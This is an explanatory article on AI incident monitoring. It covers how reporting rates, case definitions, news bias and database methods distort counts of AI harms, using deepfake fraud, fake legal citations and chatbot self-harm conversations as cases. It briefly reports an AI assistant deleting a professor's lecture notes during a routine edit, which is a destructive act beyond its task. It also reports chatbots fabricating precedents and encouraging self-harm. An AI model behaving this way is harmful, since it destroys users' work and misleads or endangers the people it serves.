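# AI incident monitoring signals that stay calibrated as harms become routine

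## What an incident signal measures and how it can drift

AI incident monitoring tracks the harm that AI systems do in use. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long collected reports of things going wrong, which has made them safer. AI has only fragments of such a system. Anyone who wants to know whether AI is doing more harm this year than last must rely on *signals*, which are regularly produced numbers that people use to judge how much harm is occurring.

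An *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm or, if the source counts near misses, to a near miss. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses two robot examples to show what counts as a near miss. If a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event qualifies because only outside help prevented an injury. It usually doesn't qualify if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

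Some AI incidents are famous. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car was involved in a death, and the company suspended all its autonomous operations while regulators in several states investigated. In 2023 a federal judge in New York punished two lawyers whose brief relied on precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The invented precedents were a curiosity at the time, but courts around the world have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Scams that use deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) have also become common. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists many voice-cloning frauds, including one that hit a game and coffee shop in Havre, Montana, early that year. A year later Atherton (2026) called deepfake fraud "a default business model." Fake citations and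 deepfake scams are now *routine harms*, meaning harms so frequent and familiar that a single case no longer surprises anyone.

Five kinds of signal provide evidence about harms like these. News stories are the most visible. Volunteers and editors compile many of those stories into incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database. Users, victims and bystanders file complaints. Some companies must report incidents by law. California, for example, requires every firm testing autonomous vehicles on public roads to report a collision within ten days. Providers also collect *telemetry*, measurements from the use of their own services. In October 2025, OpenAI reported from its telemetry that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. This figure is a *prevalence*, the share of people, conversations or documents affected in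 a given period.

### Three factors in one count

Every one of these counts mixes three things that a reader would like to see separately. The first is *exposure*, the amount of AI use that could lead to the harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Next comes the *harm rate*, the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Last is the *reporting rate*, the share of harmful events that a given signal records. Multiplied together they give the count:

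recorded cases = reporting rate × harm rate × exposure

Two papers from overlapping teams, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, warn that raw incident counts run these same three factors together. The identity itself is just arithmetic. Its use is in what it does to trends, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

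change in ln(recorded cases) = change in ln(reporting rate) + change in ln(harm rate) + change in ln(exposure)

For small changes, these logarithms are close to ordinary percentages. If exposure grows 10% in a year while the harm rate falls 4% and the reporting rate falls 6%, the count hardly moves because the changes nearly cancel. No one could detect this cancellation from the count alone.

Suppose an AI service has 10 million uses in year 1 and 100 million in year 3, and harms someone 10 times per million uses throughout. Suppose also that people stop bothering to report the harms.

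| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Change | Change in natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses) | 10 million | 100 million | ×10 | +2.30 |
| Harm rate (per million uses) | 10 | 10 | none | 0 |
| Harmful events | 100 | 1,000 | ×10 | +2.30 |
| Reporting rate | 50% | 5% | ÷10 | −2.30 |
| Reports | 50 | 50 | none | 0 |

Someone who sees only the bottom row will conclude that the problem is stable, even though ten times as many people are being harmed. Correcting for growth in usage without accounting for the reporting rate can make the signal more misleading. An analyst who divides reports by uses gets 5 reports per million uses in year 1 and 0.5 in year 3, and wrongly concludes that safety has improved by 90%.

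Incident counts can also stay flat while a technology gets safer. Abraham and colleagues studied self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from December 2020 to November 2024, a period for which California also published the miles driven. The raw counts were essentially flat, while incidents per million miles fell, though by too little to rule out chance (p = 0.274). The flat count could mean that cars became safer as driving increased, or that their safety didn't change and a smaller share of incidents was reported. Nobody had measured the reporting rate, which is needed to distinguish these explanations.

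A worked example from Mengesha and colleagues shows how far harm and exposure can diverge. They asked how many conversations in the United States involved a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage it. No source counts either number, so they estimated both from OpenAI's published figures, web traffic shares and user numbers. They estimated that at-risk conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those that went wrong rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 even though the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%. In logarithms, the change in total harm (+0.51) is the sum of the changes in the harm rate (−0.59) and exposure (+1.10). The estimates relied heavily on one company's data, extrapolated to all chatbots, and the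 team's own simulation gave only a 58.6% probability that exposure was growing while the harm rate fell. Both trends matter, because an engineer cares about the falling rate and a crisis line has to staff for the rising total.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and an entry in a public database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, make a record and pass the record on, and then the record must be picked up by the database and judged in scope. The reporting rate is the product of the shares of cases that pass each filter. If half pass each one, the rate is 1.6%. If each share slips from 50% to 40%, which might escape notice at any single stage, the rate drops by about three quarters, to 0.4%.

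### True cases, false cases and missed cases

Public health has dealt with incomplete counts for much longer than AI governance has, and it has settled terms for them. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues), issued by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2001, presents these terms as part of a full procedure for evaluating disease surveillance. The core terms fit in a two-by-two table.

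| | Harmful event happened | No such event happened |
|---|---|---|
| Signal has a record | A: true case | B: false case |
| Signal has no record | C: missed case | D: correctly absent |

*Sensitivity*, the public health term for the reporting rate, is the proportion of real cases that the system detects, A/(A+C). *Predictive value positive* is the proportion of recorded cases that are real, A/(A+B). In year 3 of the example above, A is 50 and C is 950, so sensitivity is 5%. If the system had also recorded 25 false reports, the published count would be 75 and the predictive value positive would be 67%.

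The identity gives only the true cases, A, but the published count also includes those false reports, B. The published count therefore equals reporting rate × harm rate × exposure, divided by predictive value positive. A signal can rise just because a growing share of its reports are not true cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched a second public database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), for the chatbot harms just described, and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, close to a tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. If only a separate individual case counts as real, the predictive value positive fell from about 12% to 4%. The numbers are tiny, but a plot of the raw matches would have exaggerated the rise in cases.

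What counts as real depends on the *case definition*, the written rule for what counts as one case. Public health definitions often grade cases as confirmed, probable or suspected, and German and colleagues note that a standard definition makes counts from different places easier to compare. AI trackers define cases differently. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a British tracker of fake citations that reached 100 cases in October 2026. It counts suspected and confirmed cases together, so its total adds some of B to A. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) explains that researcher Damien Charlotin's worldwide database tracks legal decisions. This unit is narrower, so a fake citation that no judge writes about falls into cell C.

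Cell C, which counts missed cases, is the hardest to fill because the signal doesn't include them. Sensitivity therefore can't be calculated from the signal alone, and measuring it generally requires a second source of data from outside the system.

The last borrowed term is *representativeness*. A representative system accurately describes how events are spread over time, place and people. AI incident records are far from representative. *Whose Risks Count? (2026)* finds that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies because the databases depend on the media. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice (2026)*, a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, reports a bias toward acute and socially alarming events. All its incidents reached the record through an adult or an institution, never through a child's own account. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents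 to Insights*, add that harms nobody has yet learned to describe are likely to be missing altogether.

Poor representativeness is a fairness problem, but it also distorts trends. Suppose a signal always records 20% of harms in English-speaking countries and 2% elsewhere. With 900 harms in English-speaking countries and 100 elsewhere, it produces 182 records. If the technology then spreads and harms elsewhere rise to 4,100 while the first group stays at 900, it produces 262. Harm has grown fivefold but the count has grown by only 44%, even though nobody became less willing to report, because all the growth was in countries where the signal records a smaller share of harms.

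### Why a signal that misses most cases can still be useful

According to German and colleagues, a system without high sensitivity can still be useful for monitoring trends "as long as the sensitivity remains reasonably constant over time." If the reporting rate doesn't change, its term in the logarithmic sum is zero, and the count grows exactly as fast as total harm.

Suppose there are 1,000 harmful events one year and 2,000 the next. A signal that captures 2% of them in both years records 20 and then 40, so it shows the doubling despite its very low coverage. A signal that captures 90% the first year and 45% the second records 900 both years, which hides the increase. The first signal is far better for judging direction, though almost anyone would initially trust the second more.

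A *calibrated signal* is one whose reporting rate is constant over time, or known well enough to correct for. Few reporting rates stay constant for long, so being able to correct for changes matters. If there are 50 reports in each of two years, and the reporting rate is known to be 50% in one and 5% in the other, dividing the reports by the rate gives 100 incidents and 1,000 incidents. Exposure needs similar care, and German and colleagues ask that the denominator come from the same source throughout when the aim is to follow a rate over time. Mengesha and colleagues base their method on the same idea, since biases cancel when one period is compared with another, provided they are stable.

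Abraham and colleagues offer one of the few direct checks on whether an AI incident database captures a steady share of incidents. They compared monthly counts of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database (0 to 4) with monthly counts of the collisions that companies had to report to California (0 to 22). If the database caught a steady share of collisions, the two series should rise and fall together. Their correlation was 0.123, and shifting one series by up to six months in either direction didn't produce a significant match, though these results alone don't prove that the share drifted.

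Counts this small vary by chance even when the database catches a constant share of incidents. The state's list also includes minor scrapes that newspapers would not report. Still, nothing in the comparison supports assuming that the database catches a steady share of incidents.

### How familiarity can shift a signal

German and colleagues say that sensitivity can change with heightened awareness, new diagnostic tests and changes in how surveillance is done. Their examples don't include people growing used to a harm, which could distort a signal in three ways.

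The most obvious way an incident signal can drift is that fewer cases get reported as a harm becomes routine. An editor who ran a story about the first fake citation in a court filing has little reason to run one about the two-thousandth. A judge may strike out the filing without writing a decision about it, and a scam victim may assume that nobody will act on a complaint. Mengesha and colleagues list novelty, drama and an obvious link to AI among the traits that make an incident likely to enter a public database, though they don't quantify the effect of novelty. If they are right, any type of harm becomes less likely to be recorded as it grows familiar, other things being equal.

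Familiarity can also change the case definition, or the legal threshold above which an event must be reported. Around the end of 2022, the AI Incident Database's editors expected the curve of new incidents to "soon become vertical," so they introduced the *variant*, a new event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms as a known incident. A new case of a familiar failure is more likely to match a known incident, and a reader who counts only separate incidents may then miss it. Editors can still open a new incident where merging would hide something important. Some single records already cover what Atherton, in the 2025 roundup, describes as thousands of separate harmful events, such as the work of a transnational fraud ring. The database also excludes "ordinary friction," and what strikes people as ordinary can change even if the written rule does not. These changes all appear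 as a falling reporting rate when measured against a fixed definition.

The third way a signal can drift is that people start to read the same count differently. Analysts judge a rise against a *baseline*, the level of the signal they treat as normal. If they compute the baseline from recent months, a slowly increasing harm raises it too and may never trigger an alarm. Abraham and colleagues borrow the word "endemic" for a harm that has settled at a persistent level and become a routine feature of a system. People can stop discussing such a harm even when it is recorded perfectly, because it no longer surprises them.

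### The opposite drift, and an open question

Reporting rates also rise. Public attention to AI leads journalists to cover stories they would once have ignored, and a new legal duty to report incidents can suddenly multiply the count. Companies that spend more on detection find more violations. OpenAI's content moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The paper cautions that better detection may explain part of the growth in actions and reports.

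The claim that familiar harms fade from view is a hypothesis. Trout and colleagues write that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, while growing public attention pushes coverage up. They suspect that underreporting "heavily dominates," but they don't measure it. Deepfake scams are among the most familiar AI harms, yet impersonation for profit was the most common theme among the 108 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between November 2025 and January 2026. Reporting may have kept pace with these scams, or they may have multiplied so fast that even a shrinking share of them accounts for many of the entries.

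The most striking figures Trout and colleagues present have the same ambiguity. From 2023 to 2025, incidents in the AI Incident Database involving generative and other frontier AI roughly doubled, while business spending on access to frontier models grew 25-fold. Incidents per dollar therefore fell to 8.7% of their starting level. That would mean a 91% fall in harm per dollar if the reporting rate stayed constant, or a 91% fall in the share of harms recorded if harm per dollar stayed constant. Spending is also a rough stand-in for exposure, since most of the incidents involve consumers and the spending is by businesses.

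Trout and colleagues also built a broader index that adds lawsuits and company disclosures to the incident counts and compares them with several measures of use. Incidents relative to use fell to about 20% of the 2023 level, which they take as a sign that the technology is becoming more reliable. Their suspicion that incidents are underreported weakens that conclusion. When they left the AI Incident Database out of the index, the ratio fell only to 31%, because the database had grown more slowly than the other series. Either fading coverage or companies getting better at finding violations would produce that gap.

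A flat incident count can mean that total harm is flat, or that harm is rising while the signal records a smaller share of it. Telling these apart requires an independent count of the harm over the years in which it went from novel to routine. If the share of events that the signal records falls over those years, the signal has drifted for that harm as it became routine. If the share stays level, a flat count means that total harm is flat, even if people have lost interest in it.

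## News coverage and public attention

Editors look for what is new, so familiar harms seem most likely to fade from view in news coverage. Incident databases that draw on this coverage also take on its biases.

Several people have to act before an event becomes a news story. Someone who knows about it, such as a victim, a lawyer or a police officer, must tell a reporter. The reporter needs enough evidence to write it up, and an editor has to choose it over the day's other stories, considering what readers will click on. In November 2026, for example, news outlets covered William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, after Anthropic's Claude deleted a year of his lecture notes during a routine edit. He got the files back, but the OECD's incident monitor, *AIM*, still included the story. Plenty of less prominent people have presumably lost files to an AI assistant without a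 reporter hearing about it.

### Causes of death and their share of the news

Deaths are a good test of how far these preferences skew coverage because governments record nearly all of them. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) examined 15 causes that accounted for 76% of US deaths in 2023, comparing each cause's share of the deaths with its share of articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together got more than half of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times. Coverage was similar across the three outlets despite their different politics.

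The terrorism ratio is so large partly because terrorists killed only 16 people in the United States that year, and ratios based on such small numbers are unstable. An earlier comparison by Owen Shen, a student who used the New York Times and The Guardian, found a skew in the same direction, with homicide covered at 31 times its share of deaths and terrorism at 3,900 times (Nieman Lab, 2019).

Our World in Data attributes much of this to novelty. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so tomorrow's headline would be the same as today's. News reports also tend to present deaths from common diseases as statistics, but murder victims as individuals with names, faces and stories. Novelty can attract coverage even when hardly anyone dies. *It Takes Two to Tango*, a study of how Israeli television covered vaccination, cites a count of US media reports from 2003, the year of the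 SARS outbreak. SARS and bioterrorism together killed fewer than a dozen people but generated over 100,000 reports, far more than smoking and physical inactivity did.

News coverage of deaths is also a poor guide to trends, because its skew changes over time. Our World in Data cites research showing that changes in death rates explain only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage. Coverage is also of little use for ranking causes of death. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) found a rank correlation of −0.02 between what kills Americans and what the media mention, which is effectively no relationship. Tobacco caused nearly 16% of deaths and got the least attention of any cause in the study.

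When researchers have a full list of events, they can directly measure the share that the news reports. *Coverage of suicide deaths in newspapers and perceptions of suicide loss survivors*, a community survey in India, used detailed interviews about 155 suicide deaths and found that newspapers had covered 61 of them, or 39%. In Australia the figure was about 1%, according to a review, *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, which also says that the media favor unusual and dramatic cases. The two studies surely differ in method, but the gap is wide enough that applying one country's reporting rate to another is risky. For most AI harms, there is no full list of events to compare with news coverage.

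### Counting AI incidents in the news

The OECD's monitor uses Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, about 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. Language models then identify incidents and *hazards* among them. Hazards are events in which AI could plausibly lead to harm, and they make up a good part of the total. Of the ten records dated November 10, 2026, four were hazards, including a forecast that AI would cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years. A count that combines incidents and hazards therefore partly measures what people worry about.

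The OECD monitor's count has grown quickly. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which summarizes Stanford's AI Index, puts it at 435 a month at the start of 2026. The monitor held about 13,664 records in late February and 18,935 in November, an increase of around 620 a month. Some of the added records may be old stories. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying earlier records with the new method, so part of any rise across that date could come from the switch. Its methodology page is also inconsistent about the average daily yield, giving about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

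In February 2026 the OECD published a study of these data, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*. It sorts the stories into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. Some themes gained share, some rose and fell intermittently, and others declined. A theme's share can fall even as the number of stories about it grows. If privacy went from 30 stories out of 100 to 60 out of 300, its share would drop from 30% to 20% even though the number of privacy stories had doubled.

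Counts from the AI Incident Database give a better idea of which harms were reported more or less often. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) presents results from a tool that sorts the database's incidents by type of risk. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. Reports of malicious use, mostly for scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. Reports of harm from interactions with chatbots, such as delusions that a chatbot encouraged, also rose. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the overall rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

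### Dividing by all AI news

Dividing the number of incident stories by the number of all AI stories is one way to adjust for growing scrutiny. The OECD does this and reports that incidents are getting more media attention but make up a shrinking share of AI news. The smaller share doesn't necessarily mean AI is becoming safer.

Dividing incident stories by all AI stories corrects for overall growth in AI coverage. If newsrooms hire more technology reporters and cover everything about AI twice as much, both counts double and the share stays the same. But the denominator also includes stories about product launches, stock prices and political speeches, so the share can change when these grow faster or slower than incident stories. The made-up numbers below show how little the share can reveal about harm.

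| What happens | Incident stories | All AI stories | Incident share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Newsrooms cover all AI topics twice as much; harm is unchanged | 200 | 20,000 | 1.0% |
| Harm doubles and all other AI news triples | 200 | 29,900 | 0.7% |
| Harm doubles, but editors run half as large a share of cases | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |

In the third row, the share falls by a third while harm doubles, because other AI news grew sharply. In the last row, the share doesn't change, because the volume of other AI news doesn't show whether editors have lost interest in one kind of harm. The OECD's ratio is therefore best read as a measure of how prominent incidents are within AI news. Converting it to a harm rate would require replacing the denominator with exposure and also knowing the reporting rate.

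### Country and politics

The choice of news outlets also affects which harms a monitor finds. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 12,385 English-language articles describing negative effects of AI, published by 105 news sites in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to sort the effects into seven categories of risk, after checking its labels against their own on a sample.

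Socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as inequality, appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. The share of articles covering malicious use ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. If a monitor moved from an even split of South African and Israeli articles to 80% South African and 20% Israeli, the share covering socioeconomic and environmental harms would rise from about 35% to 41%, even if neither the harms nor each country's coverage had changed.

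Within the United States, coverage also varied with outlets' politics. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% of those from left-wing outlets. The complaints in this category differed too. Right-wing outlets wrote about Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of color, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of color. A theme's share of the news can therefore stay the same even as the harms reported under it change.

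Allaham and colleagues studied the risks that articles mention, a broader category than incidents. They could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they tried to download, and many of the rest were behind paywalls. Any monitor that relies on freely available news has a similar gap, which widens as more newspapers add paywalls.

### Whether deepfakes faded

Deepfakes have become familiar, but so far they haven't lost news coverage. Before 2023, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in the AI Incident Database. Since then, Booth reports, deepfake video has outnumbered all three combined. A count published by Voice&Data (2026) shows deepfakes in 179 of 346 incidents in 2025, or 52%. The AI Incident Database's roundup for February to April 2026 still described deepfake scams as prominent in reporting (AI Incident Database,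 2026). This record doesn't fit a strong version of the idea that familiar harms lose coverage, in which editors stop running stories about them altogether.

A weaker version may still be true, in which coverage grows but harm grows faster, and there is some reason to suspect this happened. In November 2023 Onfido, a company that sells identity checks, reported a 31-fold increase in deepfake fraud. Booth's eightfold rise in malicious-use incidents covers about three years. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that recorded incidents grew only about a quarter as much as the fraud, even ignoring any growth in fraud after 2023. I would not rely on this comparison, because Onfido profits from alarm about deepfakes, its figure covers attempts and may start from a tiny base, and the eightfold rise includes disinformation.

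The amount of harm that one story covers has changed more visibly. The monitor logged Onfido's whole report as a single incident, OECD's *AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Surges, Prompting Defensive Innovation* (2023). In July 2026 it logged another single incident, OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), which covers $893 million of losses in the United States and £1.28 billion of fraud in Britain. Individual scams still make the news if they have a new or local angle. But once a harm is common, journalists can also cover many cases in one story about a company report or a police warning, and thousands of victims then add only one incident to the count.

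Something similar happened when users of xAI's chatbot Grok began making sexualized pictures of real women and minors around the start of 2026. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 sexualized images an hour, far too many for any newsroom to cover individually. By comparison, the numbering in the AI Incident Database had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, after years of collecting. In September 2026 the news site Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behavior, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). These episodes also reached the public as a single story, though many of them may have harmed nobody.

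Older themes give mixed evidence that coverage fades as harms become familiar. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) grouped the database's news reports by topic. They found that coverage of robot accidents dropped sharply after 2018, while self-driving cars stayed prominent in every period they examined, although both topics were familiar by then. They suggest that attention moved from robot accidents, which affected few people, to algorithms that affected many. They also warn that a dip in 2022 came from a shortfall in data collection, so an apparent decline may not reflect editors' choices. The 2025 fall in reports of misinformation and discrimination more plausibly reflects fading attention, because those concerns are old and individual cases are seldom dramatic. Without an independent count of either harm, though, the fall could also mean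 that the harm itself became less common.

### A blog post that became a study

In early 2026, news coverage of deepfake fraud led to more coverage. Atherton had written a blog post rounding up the AI Incident Database's latest entries. Most of these were based on news stories, including ones about fake videos of Thai news presenters and of Greece's finance minister. In February, Aisha Down wrote about the post in The Guardian, and the technology site Slashdot shared her article under the headline "Deepfake Fraud Taking Place On an Industrial Scale, Study Finds." The database's next roundup mentioned that The Guardian had covered its analysis.

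The original stories, the database, the newspaper article and the Slashdot post all go back to the same news reports, though a reader could easily take them for four separate pieces of evidence. Atherton's post fairly described what the database had received, but it gave no estimate of how much fraud was taking place, which many readers would expect from a study with that headline.

A loop like this could also inflate the counts. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an existing event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. The monitor also accepts summaries of fraud trends as incidents, so it could count a newspaper article about a list of old cases as a new incident.

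### Google Flu Trends

For most AI harms there is no way to check how far public attention has drifted from the harm itself, but there was for flu. In 2008 Google began using people's searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. Its engineers compared 50 million common searches with the CDC's figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that matched best. At first the estimates were reportedly 97% accurate, as *Social media: A new tool for outbreak surveillance* recounts.

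The system, Google Flu Trends, later both underestimated and overestimated flu. It missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which struck outside the usual season. The engineers had so many searches to choose from that some matched flu only because both peak in winter. They had already removed searches about high school basketball for this reason. They revised the system in 2009, and its estimates later became too high. It overestimated flu by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in the following season it estimated more than twice as many flu visits as the CDC reported. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google stopped publishing them in 2015.

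News about flu may have contributed to the high readings by sending healthy people to the search engine, as is commonly suggested. But a scare in one season can't explain two years of high readings, and the revised version handled other flu scares, including the bird flu scare of 2005–06 when applied to searches from that time. Google also began suggesting additional searches in 2011, and in early 2012 it began listing possible diagnoses for people who looked up symptoms such as a cough. Both changes probably led more people to search for flu, whether or not they had it. The OECD's change of method in 2024 could distort its trend in a similar way, because it also changed the instrument while people were using it to follow a trend.

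The CDC's figures arrived about two weeks late, but a simple forecast from them had an average error 36% lower than Google's, and a forecast combining both sources had an error 52% lower. Search data were therefore useful as a supplement to a real count, though they had failed as a replacement. AI news could be used the same way for harms that have a slower but steadier count to correct it. Analysts can also adjust statistically for media attention, but they need a measure of attention that doesn't itself change with the harm.

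### What news is good for

Journalists favor novel stories, which makes news coverage a poor guide to trends but good for picking up harms nobody was looking for. They are also independent of the companies whose products they cover, so they have more reason to look for problems than a company reporting on itself. Allaham and colleagues point out that investigative reporters helped expose the Dutch child benefit scandal and problems with COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used to predict reoffending.

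News stories can also explain how a harm happened, which a count leaves out. In November 2026 reporters in Turkey described a fraud in Kocaeli in which thieves got into people's WhatsApp accounts through the "Linked Devices" feature, used AI to imitate the way each owner wrote, and asked the owner's friends for money. A bank's fraud figures would show how much the friends lost, but anyone who read the story would also know to check which devices are linked to their account. The stories still have gaps. Booth notes that more than a third of the database's incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, often because nobody knew which tool a scammer had used.

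## Incident databases built from public reports

An incident database turns news stories into records that people can search, compare and count. The count depends on who looks for the stories and how editors or software group them into incidents. The two best-known public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, do this very differently, and the differences matter most for recurring harms.

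### One scam and six filters

If a scammer uses an AI clone of a woman's voice to trick her father into sending $5,000 for bail, the scam has to pass six filters before it becomes a database record. Mengesha and colleagues call these filters detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

The man will probably detect the fraud when he next talks to his daughter. He may not attribute it to AI, since a good human impression over a bad line would sound much the same. If he tells the police, the case will reach an incident database only if an officer records it and someone passes it on to a reporter. A volunteer then has to notice the article and submit it, or the OECD's news service has to pick it up. The story also has to meet the database's definition of an incident.

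Nobody has measured these steps for voice-cloning scams, so the pass rates below are invented. Each rate is a share of the scams that passed the previous step.

| Filter | What has to happen | Share that passes | Scams left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 10,000 |
| Detection | The victim discovers the fraud | 90% | 9,000 |
| Attribution | The victim realizes AI was involved | 40% | 3,600 |
| Recording | Police or a bank write it down | 50% | 1,800 |
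| Disclosure | The case reaches the press | 10% | 180 |
| Capture | The database picks up the story | 30% | 54 |
| Scope | The story fits the definition | 80% | 43 |

Multiplied together, these give a reporting rate of 0.43%.

Familiarity can raise attribution while lowering disclosure. Once everyone has heard of voice cloning, more victims will recognize it, and attribution might rise from 40% to 80%. But reporters prefer novel stories, so disclosure might fall from 10% to 2%. The reporting rate would then drop to 0.17%, and 25,000 scams would produce the same 43 records that 10,000 did before. Correcting for only one of these changes can make the estimate worse. An analyst who learned from a survey that victims now recognize cloned voices twice as often, and corrected only for that, would conclude that scams had halved when they had risen 2.5-fold.

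Some harms are much more likely to be reported than others. Mengesha and colleagues describe an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and draws a statement from the company. They contrast it with a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. None of the people affected can afford to bring a claim, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem. Familiarity would hardly change the count for a harm like that, because its reporting rate is already close to zero.

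### Records made by editors and by software

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit sources. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search foreign news. Which incidents the database records therefore depends heavily on what a small group reads.

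A human editor then reviews each submission. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, editors should check that the source describes a specific event, that an AI system helped cause it, that someone suffered harm or nearly did, and that the evidence is good enough. The editor files the article as a *report* and attaches it to a numbered incident. If a lawsuit or a recall follows an accident, editors normally add the new articles to the accident's existing record, even years later.

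The OECD's monitor uses software to identify and classify AI incidents in the news. According to the OECD's published method, the system processes news events from the previous one to four days. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label among them. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles. To catch duplicates, the software retrieves the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and a model checks whether the new event belongs with any of them.

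The monitor's four-day limit on adding articles to an event can split a slowly developing story into several records, because news about AI incidents often arrives much later than that. For self-driving vehicles in the AI Incident Database, Abraham and colleagues found an average gap of 170 days between an incident and the reports about it, and between seven and eight reports per incident. A few very late articles probably pull up the average gap. Even so, a crash that leads to an investigation, a lawsuit and a settlement could easily produce four records in the monitor and one in the database.

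The software can also split one event into two records on the same day. When Bitcoin fell below $50,000 in December 2026, partly over fears that AI would break its cryptography, the OECD listed two records dated December 4, "AI and Quantum Computing Fears Trigger Bitcoin Market Crash" and "AI-Driven Cryptography Fears Trigger Bitcoin Sell-Off." Both are classified as hazards and describe the same fall in price. The software also merges separate events. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2025) covers a robotaxi driving into a police standoff and repeated failures to stop for school buses in a single record. These errors wouldn't distort the trend if they stayed in proportion to the number of events. But events will be split more often if a harm attracts more lawsuits and follow-up stories as it ages, and less often if journalists increasingly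 cover it in general articles.

By mid-November 2026, the numbering in the AI Incident Database had reached 1828. In early December, the OECD's monitor listed about 19,660 records, more than ten times as many. Part of the difference comes from hazards, which made up 37% of the monitor's records when Mengesha and colleagues checked in the spring. They also found many more duplicates and general articles in the monitor than in the database, and they think the two draw on largely the same news. The gap is therefore mostly due to differences in method.

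The database has been growing faster. Its editors added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, 109 from February to April, and 148 from May to July 2026. They had added at least 210 more by mid-November. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI harm doubled in a year.

Some of the growth came from the editors' own research, as Atherton explains in the roundup for May to July. Reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and work backward through older cases. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 records in that roundup's group for political influence operations. The equivalent group in the previous roundup had 16 records, so the category grew by more than half, but it would have shrunk by almost a third without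 the Kosovo cases. Even with those cases removed, the two roundups aren't cleanly comparable, because Atherton had run similar searches of Balkan news for the previous one.

Sorting records by the date of the incident instead of the date an editor added them stops old cases from looking new, but it makes recent months look quiet because their records are still arriving. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify the database's incidents so that policymakers can follow trends. Accurate classification would help with many questions, but it can't show whether a surge in records from Kosovo reflects more harm or more searching there.

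### Rules for harms that keep happening

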